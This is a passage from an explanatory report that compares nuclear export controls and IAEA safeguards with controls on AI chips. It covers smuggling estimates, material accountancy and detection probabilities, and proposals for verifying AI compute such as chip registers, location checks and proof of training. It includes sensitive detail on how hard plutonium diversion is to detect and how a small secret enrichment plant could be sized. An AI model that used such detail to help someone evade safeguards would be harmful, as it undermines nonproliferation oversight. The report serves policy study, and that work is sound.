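CyberScoop described these measures in 2023 as ad hoc steps that an international body might one day take over. No such body has appeared, and the closest existing group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States and its partners acted outside it.

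### One government's rule or everyone's

The NSG also has to persuade Russia and China. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the group as an important part of nonproliferation and lists the Chinese regulations that implement nuclear controls. China can support these rules because they suit a country that already has nuclear weapons, whereas the chip controls target China.

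For most of its history the NSG has also been slow. It took fourteen years to add a dual-use list, whereas Commerce closed the A800 gap in twelve months. But because the NSG requires unanimous consent, its guidelines are also hard to loosen. One government would have to convince 47 others, as the United States did for India. An American president can relax a chip rule alone, and buyers, allies and companies plan with that in mind. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restriction in July as part of a trade truce that also covered Chinese rare earths.

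The two systems also treat ordinary buyers differently. The NSG says that few NPT members have ever had an application refused, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The group has an interest in describing itself this way, and outsiders have long complained that they have no say in the rules it makes for them. Still, a country under suspicion knows what it could do to improve its position. The chip regime offered China no such path for its first three years, and a Chinese hospital would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese weapons laboratory.

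Chip export controls resemble the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom aimed to preserve a military lead, not to get Moscow to accept inspections. American officials have described the purpose of the chip controls in much the same way, so the controls should not be presented as a nonproliferation regime or faulted for failing as one.

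### The missing condition

Chip exports most obviously lack safeguards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes to add them through a "Secure Chips Agreement". Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Within each country, only companies that accepted oversight could accumulate enough of these chips for a frontier training run. He would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and a registry entry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later add security features on the chips themselves.

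Under the present rules, suppliers consider only who the buyer is. His plan would have them also consider what the buyer lets others check. This would give countries a reason to cooperate, which a flat refusal doesn't. But the plan assumes that suppliers agree on the conditions and that an agency can certify that buyers meet them.

The closest existing arrangements are bilateral. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both companies report to the US government, and other governments learn only what it tells them. Nuclear trade began in a similar way. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States wrote inspection rights for itself into agreements with its customers, then handed most of the inspections over to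 the IAEA in the 1960s. The Gulf deals could develop in the same way, but only if the United States decided that gaining other countries' confidence was worth sharing the information.

### Keeping the thresholds current

Dual-use thresholds last well when the machines they cover improve slowly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) publishes list changes every year and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years, most recently in April 2026. In the 2025 change it highlights, members lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry for turboexpanders, which help produce heavy water, and added helium to the entry. The group's most thorough review, from 2010 to 2013, led to 54 amendments.

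Once the group agrees on changes, governments are slow to adopt them. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2023) reported in August 2023 that the United States was only then adopting changes the group had agreed on in June 2019 and June 2022. A four-year delay matters little for a milling machine, but if AI methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold in that time.

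Whether a chip threshold should rise or fall also depends on its purpose. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can raise the threshold as its own chips improve, as the ceiling of 21,000 set in January 2026 does. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce has to lower the threshold or cap the total number of chips. The US government has never stated in its rules which purpose a threshold serves. Selling H200s is defensible if the aim is to keep a lead, since the faster B200 stays off limits. It is much harder to defend if a run the size of the example is already dangerous, because 160,000 H200s could complete that run in the same 90 days as the H100s.

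### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low estimate would be a minor problem, but the middle one is seven-eighths of the number of chips in the example run, and the high one exceeds that number. However, the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a run needs its chips working together.

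Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 3% of the example run. In three years, at the threefold rate, the same chips would be 90% of what the run needs.

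Chinese companies can also get around the rules without smuggling, by renting computing capacity in another country. The American controls have mostly governed where chips go rather than who uses them remotely. Nuclear suppliers have no close equivalent of this problem. They willingly sell enrichment as a service because the customer receives reactor fuel, whereas a company that rents a data centre gets a trained model.

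### Does refusal create competitors?

In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked. Brazil, which relied on American fuel, turned to West Germany the following year and signed a contract that included enrichment and reprocessing plants. The unreliable American supply had given Brazil a reason to want the technology that the NSG was about to restrict.

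Critics of chip controls expect the same from China. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes demand towards smugglers, foreign providers and informal channels, where governments see less of it. Its main example is DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025 despite the controls. CyberScoop notes that China also built its atomic and hydrogen bombs under export controls. Robert Trager, a political scientist it interviewed, was sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do."

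DeepSeek is weaker evidence about Chinese chipmaking than it looks, because the company trained the model underneath R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule. The case is better evidence that the rule's threshold was badly drawn. China also began pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, and set up its first large state fund for the chip industry in 2014.

The controls have nonetheless given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had reason to prefer a low figure, and some analysts thought the number was several times higher. Huawei's best chip at the time had about 80% of an H100's speed on paper, so even Kessler's figure amounts to roughly 160,000 H100s, enough for the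 example run. That output is too much for a policy that depends on China having no AI chips, even though it is a small share of the millions that Nvidia ships.

Controls on chipmaking equipment affect the growth of Chinese chip production more than controls on chips do. Banning chip sales gives Chinese chipmakers a domestic market, but banning sales of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory keeps them from supplying it. Nuclear suppliers similarly sell reactors and fuel fairly freely but hold back the plants that make fissile material. Supporters of H200 sales also argue that China will develop its own chip industry more slowly if it can buy good chips abroad. But power reactor fuel is far below weapons grade and inspectors track it, whereas a buyer can start training AI models on an H200 the day it arrives.

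## How do nuclear safeguards detect diversion?

Inspectors track reactor fuel and other nuclear material to detect diversion, in which a state takes material out of its declared peaceful uses for a weapon or for a purpose it won't explain. Under the standard agreement, safeguards aim to provide "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity and to deter it through the risk of early discovery.

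That wording gives inspectors no numbers to work with. In 1977, an advisory group proposed values for four quantities: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detecting a loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The group offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

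### From the first declaration to the books

An NPT member without nuclear weapons accepts inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It first sends the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors check the list, and the state then reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. A national authority collects the figures from plant operators, and the IAEA audits them.

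The state also hands over design information for every facility, including its layout, its capacity and the route the material takes through it. Inspectors use the plans to decide where to measure and put cameras. They also walk through the building with the plans and look for anything that doesn't match, such as an extra pipe or hatch. Iran has refused to let them do this at one enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

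Next, the IAEA and the state divide the facilities into material balance areas. The boundary of each area has to run where somebody can measure everything that crosses it and take stock of everything inside. A power reactor usually forms a single area. A large reprocessing plant has several, which helps inspectors narrow down where a loss occurred. About once a year the operator takes stock and compares the result with the books:

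material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,950, and its operator finds 320 at the end. Then 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 320 leaves 30 kilograms unaccounted for. That is nearly four significant quantities, but there may have been no theft. Some of the plutonium may be stuck in pipes or have left with the waste, or the operator may have overestimated how much came in. The result can also be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

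### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Such gaps rarely arise where nuclear material comes in separate, identifiable pieces. A power reactor's fuel consists of sealed assemblies, each with a serial number. Inspectors can count them, and if the count doesn't match the records, either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing.

They still have to make sure that nobody has swapped in a dummy. Used fuel in a cooling pond gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can see through a special viewer, and other instruments pick up its neutrons and gamma rays. When a thorough test takes too long to repeat on every item, inspectors choose a random sample. If r of N items are dummies and the inspectors test n, the chance that they find at least one is roughly

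1 − (1 − n/N)ʳ

One assembly of used fuel from a common type of power reactor contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so two are enough for a significant quantity. If a pond holds 500 assemblies and two are dummies, testing 100 gives inspectors a 36% chance of finding at least one dummy. For a 90% chance, they would have to test about 340. That is laborious but feasible, and more testing always improves the odds.

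Diversion of bulk material is harder to detect. Reprocessing plants handle plutonium as a liquid and later as a powder, and enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas. Nobody can count material in these forms, so operators weigh containers, read the levels in tanks and send samples to a laboratory. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements and send their own samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Every measurement has an error, and the errors grow with the amount of material that passes through the plant.

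### A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would separate around 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA's standard for a good operator is a measurement error of 1% at reprocessing plants, 0.3% at uranium fuel fabrication plants and 0.2% at enrichment plants.

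Even an honest plant will therefore show a gap most years, and inspectors have to decide how large a gap should count as an alarm. Treat the 80 kilograms as a standard deviation, written σ, so that about two-thirds of honest years end within 80 kilograms of zero. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 × σ, or about 132 kilograms. The chance that they detect a real loss of D kilograms is then

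detection probability = Φ(D/σ − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. For a loss of 8 kilograms it comes to 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

| Plutonium handled in a year | Measurement error (σ) | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
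| 8,000 kg | 1%, or 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 0.5%, or 40 kg | 7% | 132 kg |
| 800 kg | 1%, or 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 800 kg | 0.5%, or 4 kg | 64% | 13 kg |

Lowering the alarm level doesn't help much. To have a 50% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms at the large plant, inspectors would have to accept false alarms in 46% of years when nothing was diverted, and each would mean accusing a government or stopping the plant for a recount. To reach 95% detection with 5% false alarms, the operator would have to measure to within 0.03%, about 33 times better than the standard.

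Drawing up the balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the error stays at 1% of the material passing through, σ falls to 6.7 kilograms a month and the chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kilograms rises to 33%. But if a thief spread the 8 kilograms over a year, taking 0.67 kilograms a month, the chance of at least one alarm that year would be 53%, compared with 46% if nothing had been taken. These figures assume that each month's errors are independent, but a badly calibrated tank gauge errs in the same direction every time, so its errors build up.

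In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at its small Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation. Officials later traced most of this to waste and radioactive decay, but 59 kilograms remained unexplained. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but the accounts alone couldn't rule out theft.

Thomas Cochran, then a nuclear specialist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates that the accounting error at reprocessing plants is usually 0.5% to 1% of throughput. He concludes that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month, with little risk of detection unless somebody informed on it. The council has argued that the significant-quantity thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, and accountancy would have almost no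 chance of detecting a loss that small. Cochran's estimate is sound for accountancy, but he doesn't calculate how much the cameras, seals and people at the plant would add to the chance of detection.

### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors make up for the weakness of the accounts by watching the routes along which plutonium could leave, a method called containment and surveillance. The thick shielding around a reprocessing plant limits the number of doors, hatches and pipes they have to watch. Cameras photograph these routes at intervals shorter than the time needed to move a heavy container. Radiation detectors register passing plutonium, and instruments in the tanks record changes in level that don't fit the declared operation. At the largest plants, inspectors are present whenever the plant is running.

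Inspectors also use seals to detect diversion of stored material. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving traces. If the seal is intact a year later, the original measurement is still valid, so inspectors can skip much of the repeated testing that a store of several hundred items would otherwise need.

This equipment can show only that nobody opened a container or carried something through a watched door, not how much material is missing, and it depends on the design information being complete. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge and may have to measure everything again, so they use two independent systems at some stores. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a dry store in Brazil with two such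 systems. It also lists reactors in the United Arab Emirates that routinely send data to inspectors elsewhere.

Enrichment plants pose a different problem, because the operator can misuse the machines without any recorded material going missing. In the early 1980s six countries, including the main operators of centrifuges, agreed on a method that lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice but limits what they can learn about the design. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the particles to laboratories, which need only a few specks to detect uranium enriched above the declared level.

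The physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, thought this greatly improved the chance of catching secret production of highly enriched uranium at a declared plant. But he saw a gap in the safeguards on low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could not verify a plant's capacity, so an operator could understate it, feed in undeclared uranium after a monthly visit, and make extra low-enriched uranium. A small secret plant could then enrich that uranium to weapons grade. Miller estimated that a secret plant making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of space. The IAEA has since developed instruments that continuously measure the enrichment of uranium in a plant's pipes, which narrows the gap where operators have installed them.

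### How soon is soon enough?

Discovering that material is missing helps little if the state already has a bomb, so the IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon. As a worst case, it assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested every other part of the bomb.

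| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh fuel or chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Cochran uses the Hiroshima bomb to check the IAEA's shortest estimate of conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. From production and shipping dates, he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts in nine days or less, which fits the estimate. But he finds the one-month detection goal puzzling, since it is supposed to match the conversion time but is longer. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could have bomb parts within 10 days, and inspectors might not notice for another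 20.

He also thinks the times for used fuel are too generous. An Oak Ridge study he cites found that a state could build a crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and have 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting it. If the state built the plant before it touched the fuel, that week would be most of the warning other governments would get. He adds that limited money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

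The worst case is a severe test, because few states could be sure that every other part of their bomb would work. A state diverting material also can't count on having the full month, since inspectors may arrive unannounced and some equipment sends data remotely. The goals are only targets, though, and a government can refuse to let inspectors in. According to a resolution text before the board of the IAEA (2026), inspectors had gone nearly a year without verifying Iran's declared highly enriched uranium.

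Cochran also objects that even a month is too short for the IAEA to write a report, its board to refer the matter to the Security Council, and diplomats to persuade a government to stop. This objection is harder to answer, because more frequent inspections wouldn't solve the problem. Once a state holds separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, how quickly it can build a bomb depends on its engineers. Governments can gain more time only by keeping such material out of a country, as the export rules try to do.

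### What the basic agreement leaves out

The methods described so far all start from what the state has declared. A comprehensive agreement obliges a state to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA has the right to check that it did. In practice, routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared facilities, so they would not reveal an undeclared centrifuge hall 50 kilometres away. The agreement also does not cover most activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. The IAEA can request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it has rarely done so, and a state that is hiding something can refuse.

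After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret programme in Iraq, the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, and the board approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts it has to:

- report on uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and on its plans for the next ten years
- describe every building on a nuclear site, and report factories that make centrifuges or other key equipment
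- report its exports of equipment on the trigger list
- let inspectors visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors may visit places that have never held nuclear material, to check that the state's account is complete. The IAEA calls this "complementary access". Inspectors can't go anywhere they like, and the state may cover up equipment or screens to protect commercial and military secrets. The protocol is voluntary, and in mid-2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force.

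### Judging a whole state

With the extra information, analysts can assess a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. For each state, a team works out every plausible route to a significant quantity, such as diverting used fuel and reprocessing it in secret. IAEA experts have defined a model of a hidden plant, with standard processing times, so that different teams reach comparable results. A route counts as near term if the state could complete it in two years or less, medium term if it would take up to five years, and long term beyond that.

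Routes that are short or involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get higher detection goals and more inspections. The team then decides how likely inspectors should be to detect each step and which tools they should use. For steps that a state might take in secret, the tools are mostly complementary access, satellite images, trade data and published research.

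By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency regards the results as consistent and reproducible. This consistency is good evidence that the agency treats similar states alike, which matters to governments that fear discrimination, but it doesn't show how often the method would find a hidden plant. The IAEA can't easily measure that, because nobody knows how many hidden plants it has missed.

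### What the IAEA concluded for 2025

Each year the IAEA issues a conclusion for every state it can assess. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol and analysts have found no sign of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

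The figures for 2025, which Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports from the IAEA's annual statement, cover 190 states:

| Kind of state | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Both agreements, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
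| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Iran | 1 | No conclusion about material at several sites |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | None |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected sites remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, outside the NPT | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |

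The exemption is an old form of the "small quantities protocol", for states with little or no nuclear material. It suspends both the requirement to submit the opening list and the inspectors' right to visit. The IAEA's board called it a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter version, but 11 states still haven't switched to it.

The broader conclusion therefore covers fewer than half of the 190 states. Most of the others aren't under suspicion. The 63 whose evaluation continues include Ukraine. The war there keeps inspectors from verifying some declared material, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The broader conclusion means that analysts looked for signs of secret work, with more information than the basic agreement gives them, and found none. It doesn't prove that no secret work exists.

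### The people and money behind it

The IAEA's own count for 2025 was nearly 3,000 field verifications at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals checked, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024, by the IAEA's figures, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations, so in 2025 they made slightly fewer visits to more places.

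The agency has nearly 300 inspectors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or roughly 50 days each. That averages about 11 days per site, but the effort varies widely. A reprocessing plant can occupy inspectors all year, while a small research reactor may need only one or two visits.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of the 2026 regular budget to nuclear verification. This is 39% of the agency's operating funds, or about €900,000 per state and €120,000 per site. Some governments also volunteer money, equipment and expertise. The secretariat asked for an increase to match inflation, but member states kept the budget at its 2025 level, 3.8% a year less than the proposal, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was the largest ever.

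## Could inspectors account for AI chips as they do for plutonium?

A few hundred inspectors could keep better count of AI chips than of plutonium. Chips are separate objects, like the sealed fuel assemblies of a power reactor. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a site and 1,000 of them are missing or fake. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, according to the sampling formula for fuel assemblies. By contrast, measurement errors at a large reprocessing plant are so great that inspectors would detect the loss of 1% of a year's plutonium only about a quarter of the time.

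Inspectors who find plutonium in its sealed store know it is not in a bomb, but a chip can train a forbidden model while sitting in its declared rack with the right serial number. Inspectors would therefore need some way to check what the chips compute, as well as a register of chips that starts at the factory, declarations of data centres, and site visits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 such measures into four grades of readiness: "currently deployable" if a working system or prototype exists, "near-term" if only engineering remains, "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but nobody has a prototype, and "speculative". Ansari worked from published descriptions and took the more cautious view where they disagreed.

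### A register that starts at the factory

Each chip would get an identity when it is made, and a register would record every later event: testing, packaging (which joins the processor to its memory), installation, resale and destruction. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. No international register exists, but Ansari rates it near-term. The H100 already leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it, so the main things missing are a shared register and an organization with the authority to maintain it.

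Inspectors could start at the packaging plants, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging and no other company can yet match its scale. Arms control offers a precedent. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Chips would be harder to spot in a truck than missiles were.

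After a chip is sold, it could help show where it is. A server sends the chip a message that can be answered correctly only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. The method can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not which building.

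Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also look for checks that could start within about a year, covering a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work. Because the US export control agency is short of staff, they prefer methods that private companies can largely run themselves. That suits American export controls, and they think it could help with international agreements too. But China would be very unlikely to accept a report from Nvidia as proof that American companies were complying.

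### What if 1% is missing?

Existing chips are harder to register. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million and other owners 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

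The 20.2 million figure is an estimate rather than a count. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch AI divides reported revenue among chip models, then uses their prices to estimate how many Nvidia sold. A 10% error in the world total would be about 2 million chips, more than twelve times the 160,000 in the example run.

If a register covered 99% of the stock, the missing 1% would be 202,000 chips, 42,000 more than the example run needs. Because chips differ in speed, the gap should also be measured in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. One per cent of that is 150,000 H100s, which could finish the run in 96 days instead of 90.

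An undeclared share of about one chip in 126 is therefore enough for the run today. That share will shrink quickly, because the stock is growing while better methods reduce the number of chips a run needs. A New York Times report of July 2026, which the chip newsletter *Weekly* quotes, expected the stock to double about every nine months. If it does, and methods improve threefold a year, the register would have to become far more accurate:

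| Years from now | World's stock of AI chips | Chips needed for the example run | Undeclared share that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 160,000 | 1 in 126 |
| 1 | 51 million | 53,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 2 | 128 million | 18,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 3 | 323 million | 5,900 | 1 in 55,000 |

By the third year, the task looks much like that for highly enriched uranium, where one significant quantity is about one part in 60,000 of the world's stock. The last row probably overstates the difficulty, because 323 million H100-type chips would draw about an eighth of the world's electricity. But even if the stock stopped growing today, better methods alone would reduce the share to about one in 3,400 by then.

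Someone would also have to bring the missing chips together before using them for a run. Many probably belong to universities, small cloud companies and other owners with nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten treat their million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but that limit is high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s.

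The statistician William Fithian is more optimistic about a census. He told Nautilus that chips leave long paper trails, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to get the tax deduction. That works for companies that pay tax, but a military laboratory has no such reason to report.

Existing unregistered chips would become less of a problem over time. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of today's unregistered chips will be out of service by the early 2030s. Inspectors would then need evidence that old chips had been scrapped rather than resold.

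### Visiting a data centre

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) looked for an equivalent, for AI developers, of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a whole state. For each equivalent, she considered whether it was technically possible, which institutions it needed, who would want it and how soon it could start.

Every nuclear facility submits an itemised list of material, and the closest AI equivalent is Krawec's "hardware inventory report", which lists a data centre's chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates the report's feasibility as low because it requires an international body with the power to demand it. She rates voluntary reports by developers as medium, and a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and shipping records as high, since independent researchers could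 build the database without anyone's permission.

The database would be useful, but it wouldn't verify much by itself. AI developers don't currently make declarations to an international body, so there would be little to compare the public record with.

The visit itself is simpler, and Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable because it needs no new technology. An inspector could compare the building with its plans, count the racks, check a random sample of serial numbers and seal equipment that is out of use. However, according to Epoch AI, most leading developers do not own the chips they use, so an inspector might need the owner's permission to enter and the developer's records to find out what the chips were doing.

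Inspections look affordable if they need to cover only large data centres. At the IAEA's rate of about €120,000 per nuclear site, inspecting the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would cost €40 million to €160 million a year. Even the upper figure is a little less than the IAEA's own verification budget. If smaller training runs became dangerous and inspectors had to cover the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, the cost would rise to €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion.

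Staff might cost more than that comparison suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Judging what a training run was for might take a senior engineer, though checking serial numbers doesn't.

### What did the chips compute?

The example run uses 160,000 chips for 90 days, so monthly visits would give inspectors a good chance to stop it before it finished. But if OpenAI could have used its whole 2025 fleet at once, the run would have taken eight and a half days, about as long as the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. In practice, the fleet is spread over many sites and no developer could use all of it so efficiently, but occasional visits would still be too slow for the biggest companies.

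The warning time also shrinks as companies install more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between a leader and a follower, puts the follower 12 months from catching up when the pause begins. A pause on training that let both sides keep buying chips for other work would shorten that time, even if neither cheated.

Inspectors need records of what the chips are used for, and some already exist. Cloud companies keep data on chip use, power and network traffic for billing. Ansari reports that programs trained on such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were cooperative, and he found no systematic tests against operators trying to mislead the programs.

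A meter on the chip would be more direct. The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. One alternative puts thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips had the feature, which would be the early to mid-2030s if work began now.

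"Proof of training" would let inspectors check a developer's account of a run after the event. In the version that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, it works roughly like this:

1. During training, software on the chip regularly saves a copy of the model weights and computes a short fingerprint of it, which would change if the weights did.
2. The fingerprints go to a server that the inspectors trust, or stay on the chip until they collect them.
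3. Inspectors later choose some chips at random and ask the developer to explain what those chips were doing.
4. They repeat a short stretch of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the next fingerprint.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips to have a good chance of catching a secret run. If 160,000 of a company's 1.7 million chips took part, a random sample of 31 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the run needed only 18,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 285 for the same chance. But the check on each chip has to be reliable, and Ansari still classes proof of training as R&D.

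Rules about running models are harder to verify than rules about training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a way to restrict chips to permitted inference would take two to six years to develop. It considers such a restriction feasible but very difficult if running the model takes more than about 64 of the best chips, and probably infeasible if the model runs on consumer hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the case of a permitted model that does forbidden research. Since inference takes few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

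*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists other things governments might want to confirm, including whether a developer ran the promised safety tests and what the results were. A chip register contains none of this information.

Some of this might not need new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes to put American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies. Using monitoring systems the companies already run, the inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could look for banned kinds of research as well as large training runs. The plan could start much sooner than on-chip meters, but it would show a rival country's inspectors nearly everything the company does.

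The readiness of the main steps looks like this, with Ansari's ratings in the last column:

| Step | Nuclear counterpart | Where it stands | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing trade records to find diverted chips | Trade data in the IAEA's assessment of a state | Researchers have demonstrated it | Currently deployable |
| Registering every chip from the factory on | Opening list and later reports | Proposed, with no technical barrier | Near-term |
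| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Remote monitoring | Nvidia has built optional software | Near-term |
| Inspecting data centres and serial numbers | Routine inspection | Methods exist, but no international inspectorate | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training from usage data | Comparing a plant's declared and actual operation | Demonstrated with cooperative operators | Currently deployable, or near-term against uncooperative ones |
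| Metering computation on the chip | Enrichment monitors in a plant's pipes | Designs only | Requires R&D |
| Proving what a training run did | None | Early protocols | Requires R&D |
| Letting a run start only if several governments sign | None | Proposed | Speculative |

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

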